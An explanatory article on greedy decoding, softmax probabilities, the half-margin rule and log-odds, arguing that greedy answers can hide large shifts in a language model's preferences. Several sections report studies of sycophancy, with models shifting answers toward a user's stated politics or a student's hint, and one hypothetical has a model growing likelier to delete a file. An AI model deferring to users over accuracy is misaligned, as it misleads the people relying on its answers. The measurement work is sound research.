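# Greedy decoding and token probabilities as measures of a language model's preferences

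## How a language model's probabilities become one answer

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots and automated agents write by computing these probabilities, picking a continuation, adding it to the text, and repeating. The simplest way to pick is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable continuation. Researchers who test models often use it because it gives one answer per question.

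A greedy answer holds much less information than the probabilities behind it. A model that gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49% has the same greedy answer as a model that gives "yes" 99%. If further training moved a model's "yes" from 51% to 99%, a test of its preferences that recorded only greedy answers would show no change.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, and the probabilities it assigns to all of them in a given context are its output distribution. Each step therefore has a finite number of options, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, so nobody can list a model's probabilities for every possible reply.

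A model does not compute probabilities directly. It condenses the context into a long list of numbers, compares that list with another list learned for each token, and so arrives at one raw score per token, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent has read "refund order please" and has a vocabulary of only four tokens, each the name of an action.

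| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | −0.451 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | −1.601 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | −1.951 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | −3.951 |

The exponentials add up to 19.125, and 12.182 divided by 19.125 is 0.637.

The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability. Some model services return this log-probability along with the text. The top two log-probabilities differ by 1.15, and so do their logits. These differences are always equal because, as Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, logits are log-probabilities up to one constant that all tokens share. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding ten to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token's logit can rise while its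 probability falls, if the other logits rise more. The difference between two log-probabilities is the log-odds of one option against the other, measured in nats. Here, 1.15 nats means that looking up the order is a little over three times as probable as escalating the case.

### From probabilities to a token

Greedy decoding picks lookup_order. It would still pick it if that token had a probability of 0.26 and the other three split the rest about evenly.

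Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities, and a dart that lands anywhere on it with equal chance. In the toy case lookup_order owns the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and escalate_case the stretch from there to 0.839, so a random number of 0.70 escalates the case. Over a hundred runs about 64 would look up the order and 36 would do something else. (The dart is usually a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats its sequence when restarted from the same seed. A sampled run can therefore be repeatable too, if everything else stays fixed.)

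Temperature adjusts how adventurous the sampling is. It is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Hydari and Iqbal recompute the example at three settings:

| Temperature | lookup_order | escalate_case | ask_clarify | deny_request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the most probable token is the same in every row. As T approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1. T can't equal zero in the formula because that would mean dividing by zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding.

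Many systems also remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. Such settings improve the prose, but the frequencies of the sampled answers no longer match the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ recommends sampling at temperature one with no tokens removed when studying the distribution itself.

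### Several tokens in a row

Most answers are more than one token long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable answer.

Suppose a model must name a city. Its first token is "New" with probability 0.55 or "Los" with probability 0.45. The next token after "New" is "York" (0.60), "Delhi" (0.25) or "Orleans" (0.15), and after "Los" it is "Angeles" with probability 0.98. Greedy decoding takes "New", then "York". New York has a probability of 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, while Los Angeles has 0.45 × 0.98 = 0.44. Greedy decoding picks the less probable city because the probability of "New" is the sum of the probabilities of three cities. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says the main drawback of greedy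 decoding is that it can miss a highly probable word that follows a less probable one.

The complete greedy text also becomes less probable as it gets longer. If the leading token had a probability of 0.637 at each of ten steps, only about one sample in ninety would match the greedy text. That text might still be more probable than any other single text, but it would hardly be typical of what the model writes.

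### Why evaluators decode greedily

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that researchers commonly run a benchmark either by decoding greedily and reporting a single run, or by sampling several attempts per question and reporting how often they succeed. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much compute as one answer, so many researchers settle for a single run.

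A fixed answer also makes comparisons cleaner. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised the limit on answer length from 8 tokens to 1,024, and one small model's accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. Verma used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling did not contribute to the difference. Software teams also want repeatable answers when they check that a new version of a system still behaves like the old one. Repeatable answers are useful, too, when one model grades another's output (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

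Greedy decoding is only approximately repeatable. Computers round when they add, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the chip is handling. The most likely token usually stays the same, but Yuan and colleagues show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two texts diverged from there. Across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, one model's greedy accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The variation vanished with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. They advise sampling repeatedly where the budget allows, and otherwise decoding greedily in 32-bit.

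Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to judging a model by its greedy answer, even when that answer is the same on every run. They argue that a model defines a distribution over answers, which the usual test reduces to a single output marked right or wrong. They compared greedy answers with the majority vote of ten samples on four language-understanding tasks, and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept when they reworded the questions. Claude kept a share of 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with the vote. Because the second method adds both randomness and voting, the comparison is weak evidence that randomness itself helps. But the two methods could score differently only if the greedy answer and the most frequent sampled answer disagreed on some questions, as in the New York and Los Angeles example above. Joshi and colleagues still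 recommend fixed outputs for debugging and regression tests.

Greedy decoding also discards information about every option except the most probable one. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) examines choices among lettered options in which the model also names an option it rejected. The rejected option tended to be the second most probable, with 1.4 to 2.4 times the probability of the third. A record of greedy answers would not show this ranking or any later changes in it.

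For some commercial models, users can get neither the greedy answer nor the probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports that GPT-5-nano rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are not available for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, although one poster did get some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. When neither the greedy answer nor the probabilities are available, a tester can only ask the model the same question many times and count the answers.

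### What counts as a preference

"Preference" here means the relative probability a model gives to competing options in a stated context, and implies nothing about feelings or desires. Huang and Liu (2026) use nearly the same definition in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. Their test question, "Give me a number between 1 and 30", has thirty correct answers, so knowledge and accuracy do not explain which one a model chooses. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, put 79% of the probability it gave to the thirty candidates on 17. The larger Qwen3-8B put 53% on 15 and 47% on 17. Someone who saw only the top answers would conclude that one model favours 17 and the other 15, and would miss that the larger model is split almost evenly between the two. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because under greedy decoding a model can give the same answer a hundred times without concentrating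 its probability on it.

Other researchers infer preferences the same way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studies the tendency to agree with users. It subtracts the log-probability of the answer a user suggests from that of the model's own answer, and counts a positive difference as a preference for the model's own answer. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities of HIGH and LOW as ratings of a patient's risk. When log-probabilities are available, a single pass through the model can provide these figures, as *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) points out, while estimating them from samples takes many runs. The figures do not always agree with what the model then writes or does.

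### A changed answer, a changed probability, a changed average

Retraining a model, editing it or rewording its question can produce three kinds of change. A changed answer, or flip, means that a different option is now the most probable. A changed probability means that probability has moved between options, with or without a flip. A changed average means that a score over many questions, such as accuracy, has changed.

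Huang and Liu altered the activity of one neuron in Qwen3-4B just before the model gave its number, using eighteen wordings of the request. The log-odds of 17 against 15 fell for all eighteen, by 0.28 nats on average, but the most probable answer changed for only one. For that wording, the probability of 17 fell from 0.596 to 0.492 and that of 15 rose from 0.404 to 0.507.

They chose this wording for closer study because its answer flipped, so it is weak evidence of how often flips occur. Comparing it with a new wording, which they tested at a slightly stronger dose, is more informative. In the wording that flipped, the lead of "7" over "5" as the second digit shrank by 0.42 nats, from 0.39 to −0.03. In the new wording, the lead shrank by a similar amount, 0.36 nats, from 10.93 to 10.57. The answer stayed 17 because "7" was still favored by about 39,000 to 1, down from about 56,000 to 1.

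The greedy answer can change from right to wrong even when the correct token becomes more probable. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how further training can make private data resurface, gives an example with three tokens, the first of which is correct. Their probabilities go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.41, 0.45 and 0.14. The greedy answer switches to the second token because its probability rose more than the first's.

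The change in greedy accuracy equals the number of questions newly answered correctly minus the number newly answered wrongly, divided by the total, so gains and losses cancel. If 12 answers in 100 turn right and 12 turn wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 24 answers have flipped. The average probability of the correct answers can go up or down independently of both counts. Felicio (2026) observes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that a company that stores a model's replies for reuse cares about flips. Someone studying what training did to a model's leanings needs the probabilities.

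A model's probabilities can move a long way from one option towards another while its greedy answers stay the same. When this happens, and how an observer could find out, depends largely on the margin, which is the most probable option's lead over the second before the shift.

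## How far the probabilities can move before the greedy answer changes

Here, "margin" means the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options, and "lead in nats" means the difference between their log-probabilities. If a model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, the margin is 0.60 and the lead is 1.39 nats.

When the options are "yes" and "no", the greedy answer is "yes" whenever its probability is above 50%. With more options, the greedy answer is the most probable one.

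### The half-margin rule

Total variation measures how much probability has moved between two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TV = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Both distributions add up to one, so whatever probability some options lose, others gain. The sum counts this probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so halving the sum gives the share that moved. Total variation is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when no option has a nonzero probability in both.

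Felicio proves that if the most probable token changes, the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities is at least half the margin. Let p be the probabilities before the change and q those after it, and let A be the most probable token under p and B the most probable token under q.

1. B was at best the runner-up before the change, so the margin is at most p(A) − p(B).
2. B leads after the change, so q(B) − q(A) is zero or more. Adding it to p(A) − p(B) can't make the total smaller. The new total is [p(A) − q(A)] + [q(B) − p(B)], which is A's loss plus B's gain.
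3. All the losses together equal the total variation, and so do all the gains. Neither A's loss nor B's gain can be larger than that.

The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation. Turned around, a shift smaller than half the margin cannot change the greedy answer, whichever options it involves. (Felicio also checked 2.76 million token positions where compressing a model had changed the top token, and the rule held at every one.)

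No stricter rule is possible. The cheapest way to change an answer is to take probability from the leader and give it to the runner-up. Moving exactly half the margin produces a tie, and anything more produces a flip. For two options the distances are:

| Leading option | Other option | Margin | Shift that produces a tie | Lead in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
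| 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 4.60 |

In the fourth row, the other option's probability can rise from 5% to 49%, and a test that records only greedy answers will not detect the change.

The rule applies to one token at a time, given the same preceding text. A greedy text of a hundred tokens stays the same only if the most probable token at every position remains the most probable. Long texts therefore change much more easily than one-word answers.

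### Three worked examples

Each row below shows the probabilities of three options before and after a change to a model.

| Before | After | Half the margin | Total variation | Log-odds of first against second | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.73 → 0.09 | same |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.11 → 2.30 | same |
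| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.13 → −0.09 | changes |

In the first row, the model is at first twice as likely to choose the first option as the second, and later almost equally likely to choose either. A hundred samples would show this shift, with about 62 for the first option and 30 for the second before it, and about 48 and 44 after. But the greedy answer could not have changed, because the total variation is less than half the margin.

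The greedy answer cannot change while the KL divergence between the original distribution and the new one (the average log-ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the original) stays below a threshold. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) derives this threshold for systems in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. The threshold is the divergence between the original and the closest distribution in which the top two options tie. That distribution gives both options the average of their original probabilities, which here is 0.46, and the resulting threshold is 0.057 nats. The shift in the first row is 0.044 nats, so this test also rules out a change in the greedy answer.

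The second row shows that a shift larger than half the margin doesn't always change the greedy answer. Forty percent of the probability, sixteen times the half-margin, moves from the second option to the third. The greedy answer and the margin stay the same. If the second option were "ask the user first" and the third "delete the file", the model would have become nine times as likely to delete the file. The greedy answer also stays the same when probability moves towards the leader, as when "yes" goes from 51% to 99%.

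In the third row, which is the example from *Sleeping Secrets*, the correct token becomes more probable but is no longer the greedy answer. Language models usually train on a loss, which for a single token is minus its log-probability. Here the loss on the correct token falls from 0.92 to 0.89, so by that measure training has helped. The second option overtakes it by taking probability from the third, whose probability falls by 0.11. *Sleeping Secrets* also proves that greedy decoding is sure to produce a given answer after training if the correct token keeps a positive lead over every competitor at every position in the answer. The probability of the correct answer alone isn't enough to show that this condition holds.

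### Changed answers with almost no change in preference

A new greedy answer doesn't necessarily reflect a new preference, because rounding alone can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. In the case that Yuan and colleagues describe, "know" led "have" by only about 0.125 nats in the first run, and the two swapped places in another.

Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often rounding changes the text that greedy decoding produces. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, answer 150 school mathematics and science questions in up to 128 tokens each. The reference run computed one token per pass. They then ran the same questions in three other ways common in serving software, all of which would produce identical text if computers didn't round. Checking four guessed tokens in a single pass changed 60% of the texts, padding the prompts to a standard length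 changed 68%, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. Repeating the reference run on 60 of the questions changed none of the texts, so the differences came from how the software arranged the arithmetic.

All 296 first differences occurred where the reference run's top token led by 0.375 nats or less. If only two tokens are in contention, that is at most 59% against 41%. The median lead at these points was 0.125 nats, compared with 3.12 nats across all positions, and 39% of them were exact ties. Ties are common because the model used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 0.125, so two slightly different logits often round to the same value.

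When Khan and Kumar R fed the model the same fixed text under two of these arrangements, the top token flipped at only 37 of 5,253 positions, or 0.7%. But each new token is another chance for a flip, and the texts usually diverge after the first one. With four-token checking, 32% of texts had diverged by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. Near ties and divergence were both about half as common in the mathematics answers as in the science answers.

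Most of these changes did not affect the conclusion. In 192 pairs of differing texts that both named an option on the multiple-choice science questions, the option changed only twice. The test covered very small models on one graphics card, and the text limit cut off most of the mathematics answers before the final number. Still, comparing long greedy texts from before and after training would show many changes even if training had done nothing, so comparing the options the texts name would be much safer.

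The reference run should not be treated as the model's true answer either. Khan and Kumar R repeated the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic on another set of texts. The reference run picked a different token from the 32-bit model at 34 of 5,380 positions, and four-token checking differed from it at 24 positions.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports the same pattern in a different small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Processing 32 prompts together instead of one at a time changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions. The lead was under 0.05 nats at all 62, though only 4.3% of all positions had leads that small. In a separate comparison of number formats, the top token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16, which is a finer 16-bit format, and never in 32-bit.

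A repeatability test that finds no differences at one text length or batch size can miss differences that appear at another. In bfloat16, a closely related model showed no rounding differences on texts of 512 tokens. On texts of 384 tokens, batches of 32 also showed none, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the lead at about 54% of positions. Verma found that a larger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a different 58th token when the same prompt ran in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128. This was a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

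Training can make flips rarer by widening the top token's lead. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* added a penalty whenever a model's top two logits were too close, whichever token was correct. Token flips fell by 35%, the share of texts that diverged fell from 54% to 38%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. By the half-margin rule, a greedy test would also miss larger genuine shifts when leads are wider.

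### Greedy leads that became ties

Small differences can matter more when each choice affects the next. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) built video game players from two models. A fast model picks about fifteen actions per second, and a slow model advises it about once per second, either through text or through a learned set of numbers. Li and Shi scored each kind of advice over twelve rounds of play to see which works better.

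With greedy decoding, text advice scored 125 on Q\*bert and numerical advice scored 50. Each score was the same in all twelve rounds because the same actions led to the same situations, which led to the same actions, so the twelve rounds are no more informative than one. On Seaquest, numerical advice scored 80, again the same in every round, and text advice scored 63.

Both greedy leads became ties when Li and Shi sampled the actions. Text averaged 140 and numbers 125 on Q\*bert at a temperature of 0.5, and text averaged 143 and numbers 135 on Seaquest at a temperature of 1. Neither difference was statistically significant. One Q\*bert run at a temperature of 1 reversed the greedy result, with 250 for numbers and 88 for text, but a later run at the same setting gave 188 for numbers and 177 for text. The sampled scores are also noisy, since each comes from only twelve rounds.

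Li and Shi think the numerical advice varied too little to matter under greedy decoding. It changed by only 3% to 8% from one piece of advice to the next, which was rarely enough to change the most probable action but could still shift the odds among the other actions. The Space Invaders results show how much greedy decoding can distort a comparison. With greedy decoding, the fast model scored 107 without advice and 15 to 18 with either kind of advice, so the advice looked disastrous. When Li and Shi sampled the actions instead, all three versions scored between 107 and 117.

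A greedy score is still the right measure for a model that will always play greedily. On Ms. Pac-Man, numerical advice got its best score, 628, with greedy decoding, compared with a best score of 401 for text. But this result describes only one way of playing, so it is weak evidence about how the advice changed the model's preferences among actions.

How often the greedy answer changes is also a poor measure of how far the probabilities move. Li and Shi compared the fast model's action probabilities with and without advice text in the prompt, at up to twenty moments in each game. The most probable action changed in 70% of cases on both Seaquest and River Raid, but the average KL divergence was 1.00 nats on Seaquest and 0.24 on River Raid.

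### Why greedy answers can work across many questions

Greedy decoding does much better when a study averages over many questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. They asked each question first with no introduction, then introducing the asker as "a conservative Republican", then as "a progressive Democrat". They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by its distance from Democratic respondents' answers.

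All six models moved away from the Democratic answers when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel estimated the size of the move from four samples per question at a temperature of 1, and again from one answer at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Shift, four samples | Shift, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
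| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5 | 0.228 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| Mean | 0.150 | 0.148 |

The greedy answers alone would have led to the same conclusion. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) found similar agreement when testing five models' tendency to give in to users. Every average over three sampled runs was within four points of the greedy score.

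But the political audit is a less demanding test than it looks, because in most cases a model gave the same letter in all four samples, leaving little for greedy decoding to miss. (GPT-5 may not have decoded greedily, since the smaller GPT-5-nano accepts only the default temperature.) The two methods also agreed less well on the small shift that followed when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The mean shift was −0.012 with greedy decoding, slightly towards the Democratic answers, and 0.000 with the four samples. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, the methods disagreed about the direction of the shift.

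Greedy answers should nevertheless track a shift across many questions. Suppose each question has two options, A and B, and the log-odds of A against B are spread evenly from −4 to 4 nats across the questions. If training adds 0.5 nats to all of them, the greedy answer changes from B to A on the questions that started between −0.5 and 0. These are one in sixteen of the questions, so A's share of the greedy answers rises by 6.25 percentage points. A's average probability rises by nearly the same amount, 6.0 points.

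The greedy answer to any single question badly misstates the shift because it changes completely or not at all. Over a large set of questions, these errors roughly cancel, since the few flips overstate the change by about as much as the many unchanged answers understate it. A tester would expect about 31 flips in 500 questions, but only one or two in 20, and could easily see none in a set that small.

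### When pooling fails

The cancellation depends on having enough questions near a tie. Suppose instead that A's log-odds over B range evenly from 2 to 6 nats across the questions, and training subtracts 1.5 nats from each. A still leads on every question, so no greedy answer changes, however many questions there are, but B's average probability rises from 3% to 12%. A tester who can see the probabilities beforehand can avoid missing this shift by choosing questions on which the model is close to a tie.

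Felicio extends the half-margin rule to a whole set of questions. For any margin h, the share of answers that flip is at most the share of questions with a margin below h, plus twice the average total variation divided by h. The second term covers questions with margins of at least h. Each of these needs a total variation of at least h/2 to flip, and the average limits how many can move that far. If every margin is at least 0.8 and the average total variation is 0.04, at most 10% of the answers can flip. The actual share can be far lower, and may be zero.

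Pooling can also hide shifts that cancel out. If training moves the model towards A on half the questions and towards B on the other half, the average may not change. This problem affects average probabilities as much as greedy answers, and only a question-by-question comparison will reveal it.

A mixture of narrow and wide margins is worse, because greedy answers can then show a shift in the wrong direction. In a set of a hundred questions, for example, A's probability might rise from 49% to 51% on ten and fall from 95% to 80% on the other ninety. A's share of the greedy answers would rise from 90% to 100%, even though its average probability fell from 90% to 77%.

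Pooling also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. He compared their answers with the average answers of people in several countries, using the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Between pairs of countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

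The decoding method sometimes changed the results substantially. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, it differed from Americans by 0.022 with sampling, about as much as Western countries differ from one another. With greedy decoding, it differed by 0.188, much more than Germans differ from Iranians. EuroLLM 9B's difference barely changed under the same conditions, from 0.125 with sampling to 0.130 with greedy decoding.

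One likely cause is that Libovický asked all the questions in a single conversation. Each answer became part of the context for later questions, so an unusual greedy answer early on could affect many that followed. The 143 answers in a greedy run are so closer to one observation than to 143 independent ones, like the twelve identical rounds of Q\*bert. His sampling settings also favored more probable tokens, so the sampled answers don't exactly match the models' own distributions.

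Libovický measured how far each model was from a human population, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far each model moved when the prompt changed. Greedy decoding could give the wrong distance from the population but get the movement about right, if its error were the same before and after the prompt changed. The errors may not be the same if training has widened or narrowed the model's margins. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples.

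## Measuring a preference from the probabilities of the options

A tester who can read a model's probabilities can detect a change in preference even when the model still chooses the same option. With two options, the tester measures the preference in a given prompt by subtracting one option's probability from the other's. To measure how much some influence changes that preference, the tester subtracts the difference without the influence from the difference with it.

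### Log-odds between two options

Log-odds, the difference between two options' log-probabilities, equal the difference between the logits when each option is a single token, because the softmax total cancels:

log [p(A) / p(B)] = log [exp(z(A)) / exp(z(B))] = z(A) − z(B)

Log-odds of zero mean the two options are equally probable, and the sign shows which is more probable. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The log-odds depend only on the ratio of the two options' probabilities, not on how much probability goes to other tokens. If A and B fall from 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.10 because the model has become more likely to refuse, their log-odds stay at 0.69.

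The same shift in log-odds can look large or negligible as a change in probability, depending on where it starts. Adding 2.61 nats multiplies the odds by 13.6. If two options share all the probability, the effects are:

| Probability of A before | Probability of A after | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | stays B |
| 1% | 12% | stays B |
| 5% | 42% | stays B |
| 10% | 60% | changes to A |
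| 95% | 99.6% | stays A |
| 99% | 99.93% | stays A |

The probabilities barely change in the first and last rows, even though the odds change by the same factor as in the row where the answer flips.

The figure of 2.61 nats comes from an experiment on moral judgments. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked small open models whether the actions in short scenarios were acceptable. Some questions cited a social rule, and others were about the effects on the people involved. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark questions, so Shi measured log-odds, reasoning that changes in the probability itself would be negligible.

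Shi then added a fixed vector to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B to push its judgments in a chosen direction. In some test scenarios, the rule and the effects pointed to opposite answers. On the ten questions about effects from these scenarios, the log-odds of "acceptable" rose by 2.61 nats on average, but no answers changed. On the ten matching questions about rules, the log-odds moved by a comparable amount and three answers changed, raising accuracy from 40% to 70%.

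Shi takes this contrast as evidence that the vector acts differently on the two kinds of question. The log-odds offer little support for that reading, since they moved by about the same amount in both sets. A shift of 2.61 nats can change an answer from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" only if the probability of "acceptable" started between about 7% and 50%. The three flips may therefore reflect the questions' starting probabilities, and ten questions of each kind are too few to tell.

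Log-odds are sensitive enough that even random vectors can move them, so an experiment like this needs a control. At a lower strength, Shi's vector moved them by 1.72 nats on average, while two random vectors of the same length moved them by 0.78 and 0.64.

A large shift can also make almost no practical difference. Raising an option's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 nats to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Anyone who wants to know how often a model will choose an option needs the probability as well.

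### Several wordings of one answer

A model can usually give the same answer in several ways, and comparing only one wording of each answer can produce the wrong result. Suppose a model's possible replies are "Yes" (0.40), "No" (0.35) and "Definitely not" (0.25). The greedy reply is "Yes", and the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are 0.13. But the two replies that mean no have a combined probability of 0.60. Using that total gives log-odds of log (0.40 / 0.60), or −0.41, so the model leans towards no.

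The general formula is the log of the total probability of one answer's wordings minus the log of the total probability of the other answer's wordings. Shi used four wordings for each answer: "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" for one, and "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no" for the other.

If the probabilities of replies with the same meaning aren't summed, a change in style can look like a change in preference. Suppose the model in the example becomes less emphatic. Its probabilities might become 0.40 for "Yes", 0.55 for "No" and 0.05 for "Definitely not". The greedy reply changes from "Yes" to "No", and the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" fall from 0.13 to −0.32. But the total probability of a negative reply is still 0.60, and the log-odds of "Yes" against the two negative replies combined are still −0.41.

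When an option can be worded in several ways, the sum over those wordings has to use probabilities, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If a wording has several tokens, the sum has to use the probability of the whole phrase, because the first token may also begin a wording of the opposite option. For example, "Definitely" could begin either "Definitely not" or "Definitely yes".

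The lists should also cover most of what the model is likely to write. If the wordings for "acceptable" total 0.015 and those for "unacceptable" total 0.005, the log-odds are 1.10, a preference of three to one. The other 98% of the probability is on words in neither list, so this preference describes only a small part of what the model might write. Reporting the combined total alongside the log-odds would show how little the lists cover.

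Many tests ask for a single letter, such as A or B, so that each option has one main wording. But a model may give one letter a higher probability regardless of which option it stands for.

### The paired shift

Log-odds in a single prompt combine the model's view of the options with any liking it has for a particular word, letter or position. Comparing two prompts removes much of the second part. The paired shift is the log-odds with an influence present minus the log-odds without it:

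paired shift = log-odds with the influence − log-odds without it

Suppose a user's opinion raises the log-odds of the option that the user favors from −3.0 to −0.5. The paired shift is 2.5 nats. The option's probability relative to its rival rises from 5% to 38%, but the greedy answer stays the same. If the model's bias toward one letter adds 0.8 nats in both prompts, subtracting one log-odds value from the other removes it.

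Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *THESIS-MoE* and call it "belief push". They took 8,234 two-option questions in which a user states an opinion and wrote a matching version of each without the opinion. The user favored option A in half of the questions and option B in the other half, so that a model's preference for either letter would not be mistaken for deference.

Hassani and colleagues' definition separates sycophancy from agreement by not counting a model as sycophantic if it would have chosen the user's option anyway. The push is positive when the user's opinion moves the model towards the user's option, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it moves the model away. They also report a greedy counterpart, the change in how often the model's top choice is the user's option. They prefer the push for tuning corrections because it varies smoothly, while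 the top choice either changes or doesn't.

Telling three open models to be objective increased the average shift in log-odds caused by the user's opinion, by 29% in OLMoE, 8% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 24% in Granite. A larger average shift doesn't necessarily mean that the models changed more answers, but it suggests that the instruction failed to make them ignore the user's opinion.

A paired shift of zero isn't always an improvement, because a model could reach it by becoming indifferent between the options in both prompts. To guard against this, Hassani and colleagues penalized their trained correction for changing the log-odds in the version without an opinion. The correction still removed 90% of the push in OLMoE, 63% in Qwen and 32% in Granite. Reporting both log-odds, not just their difference, lets readers check whether the model has become indifferent.

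### A student's suggestion

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested how far a student's remark sways a model that is helping with a multiple-choice question. The 14,042 questions came from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, and each had four options. Five OpenAI models answered every question under five conditions:

- The student mentions no option.
- The student is torn between the correct option and an incorrect one.
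- The student is torn between two incorrect options.
- The student asks whether the answer is the correct option.
- The student asks whether the answer is an incorrect option.

Arvin compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the student mentioned nothing:

| Model | Changed to an option the student mentioned | Changed to another option | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% | 93.0% |
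| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.3% | 2.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 2.8% | 78.4% |

GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, answered 68% of the questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy rose by as much as 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the correct option, and fell by as much as 15 when the student mentioned only incorrect ones.

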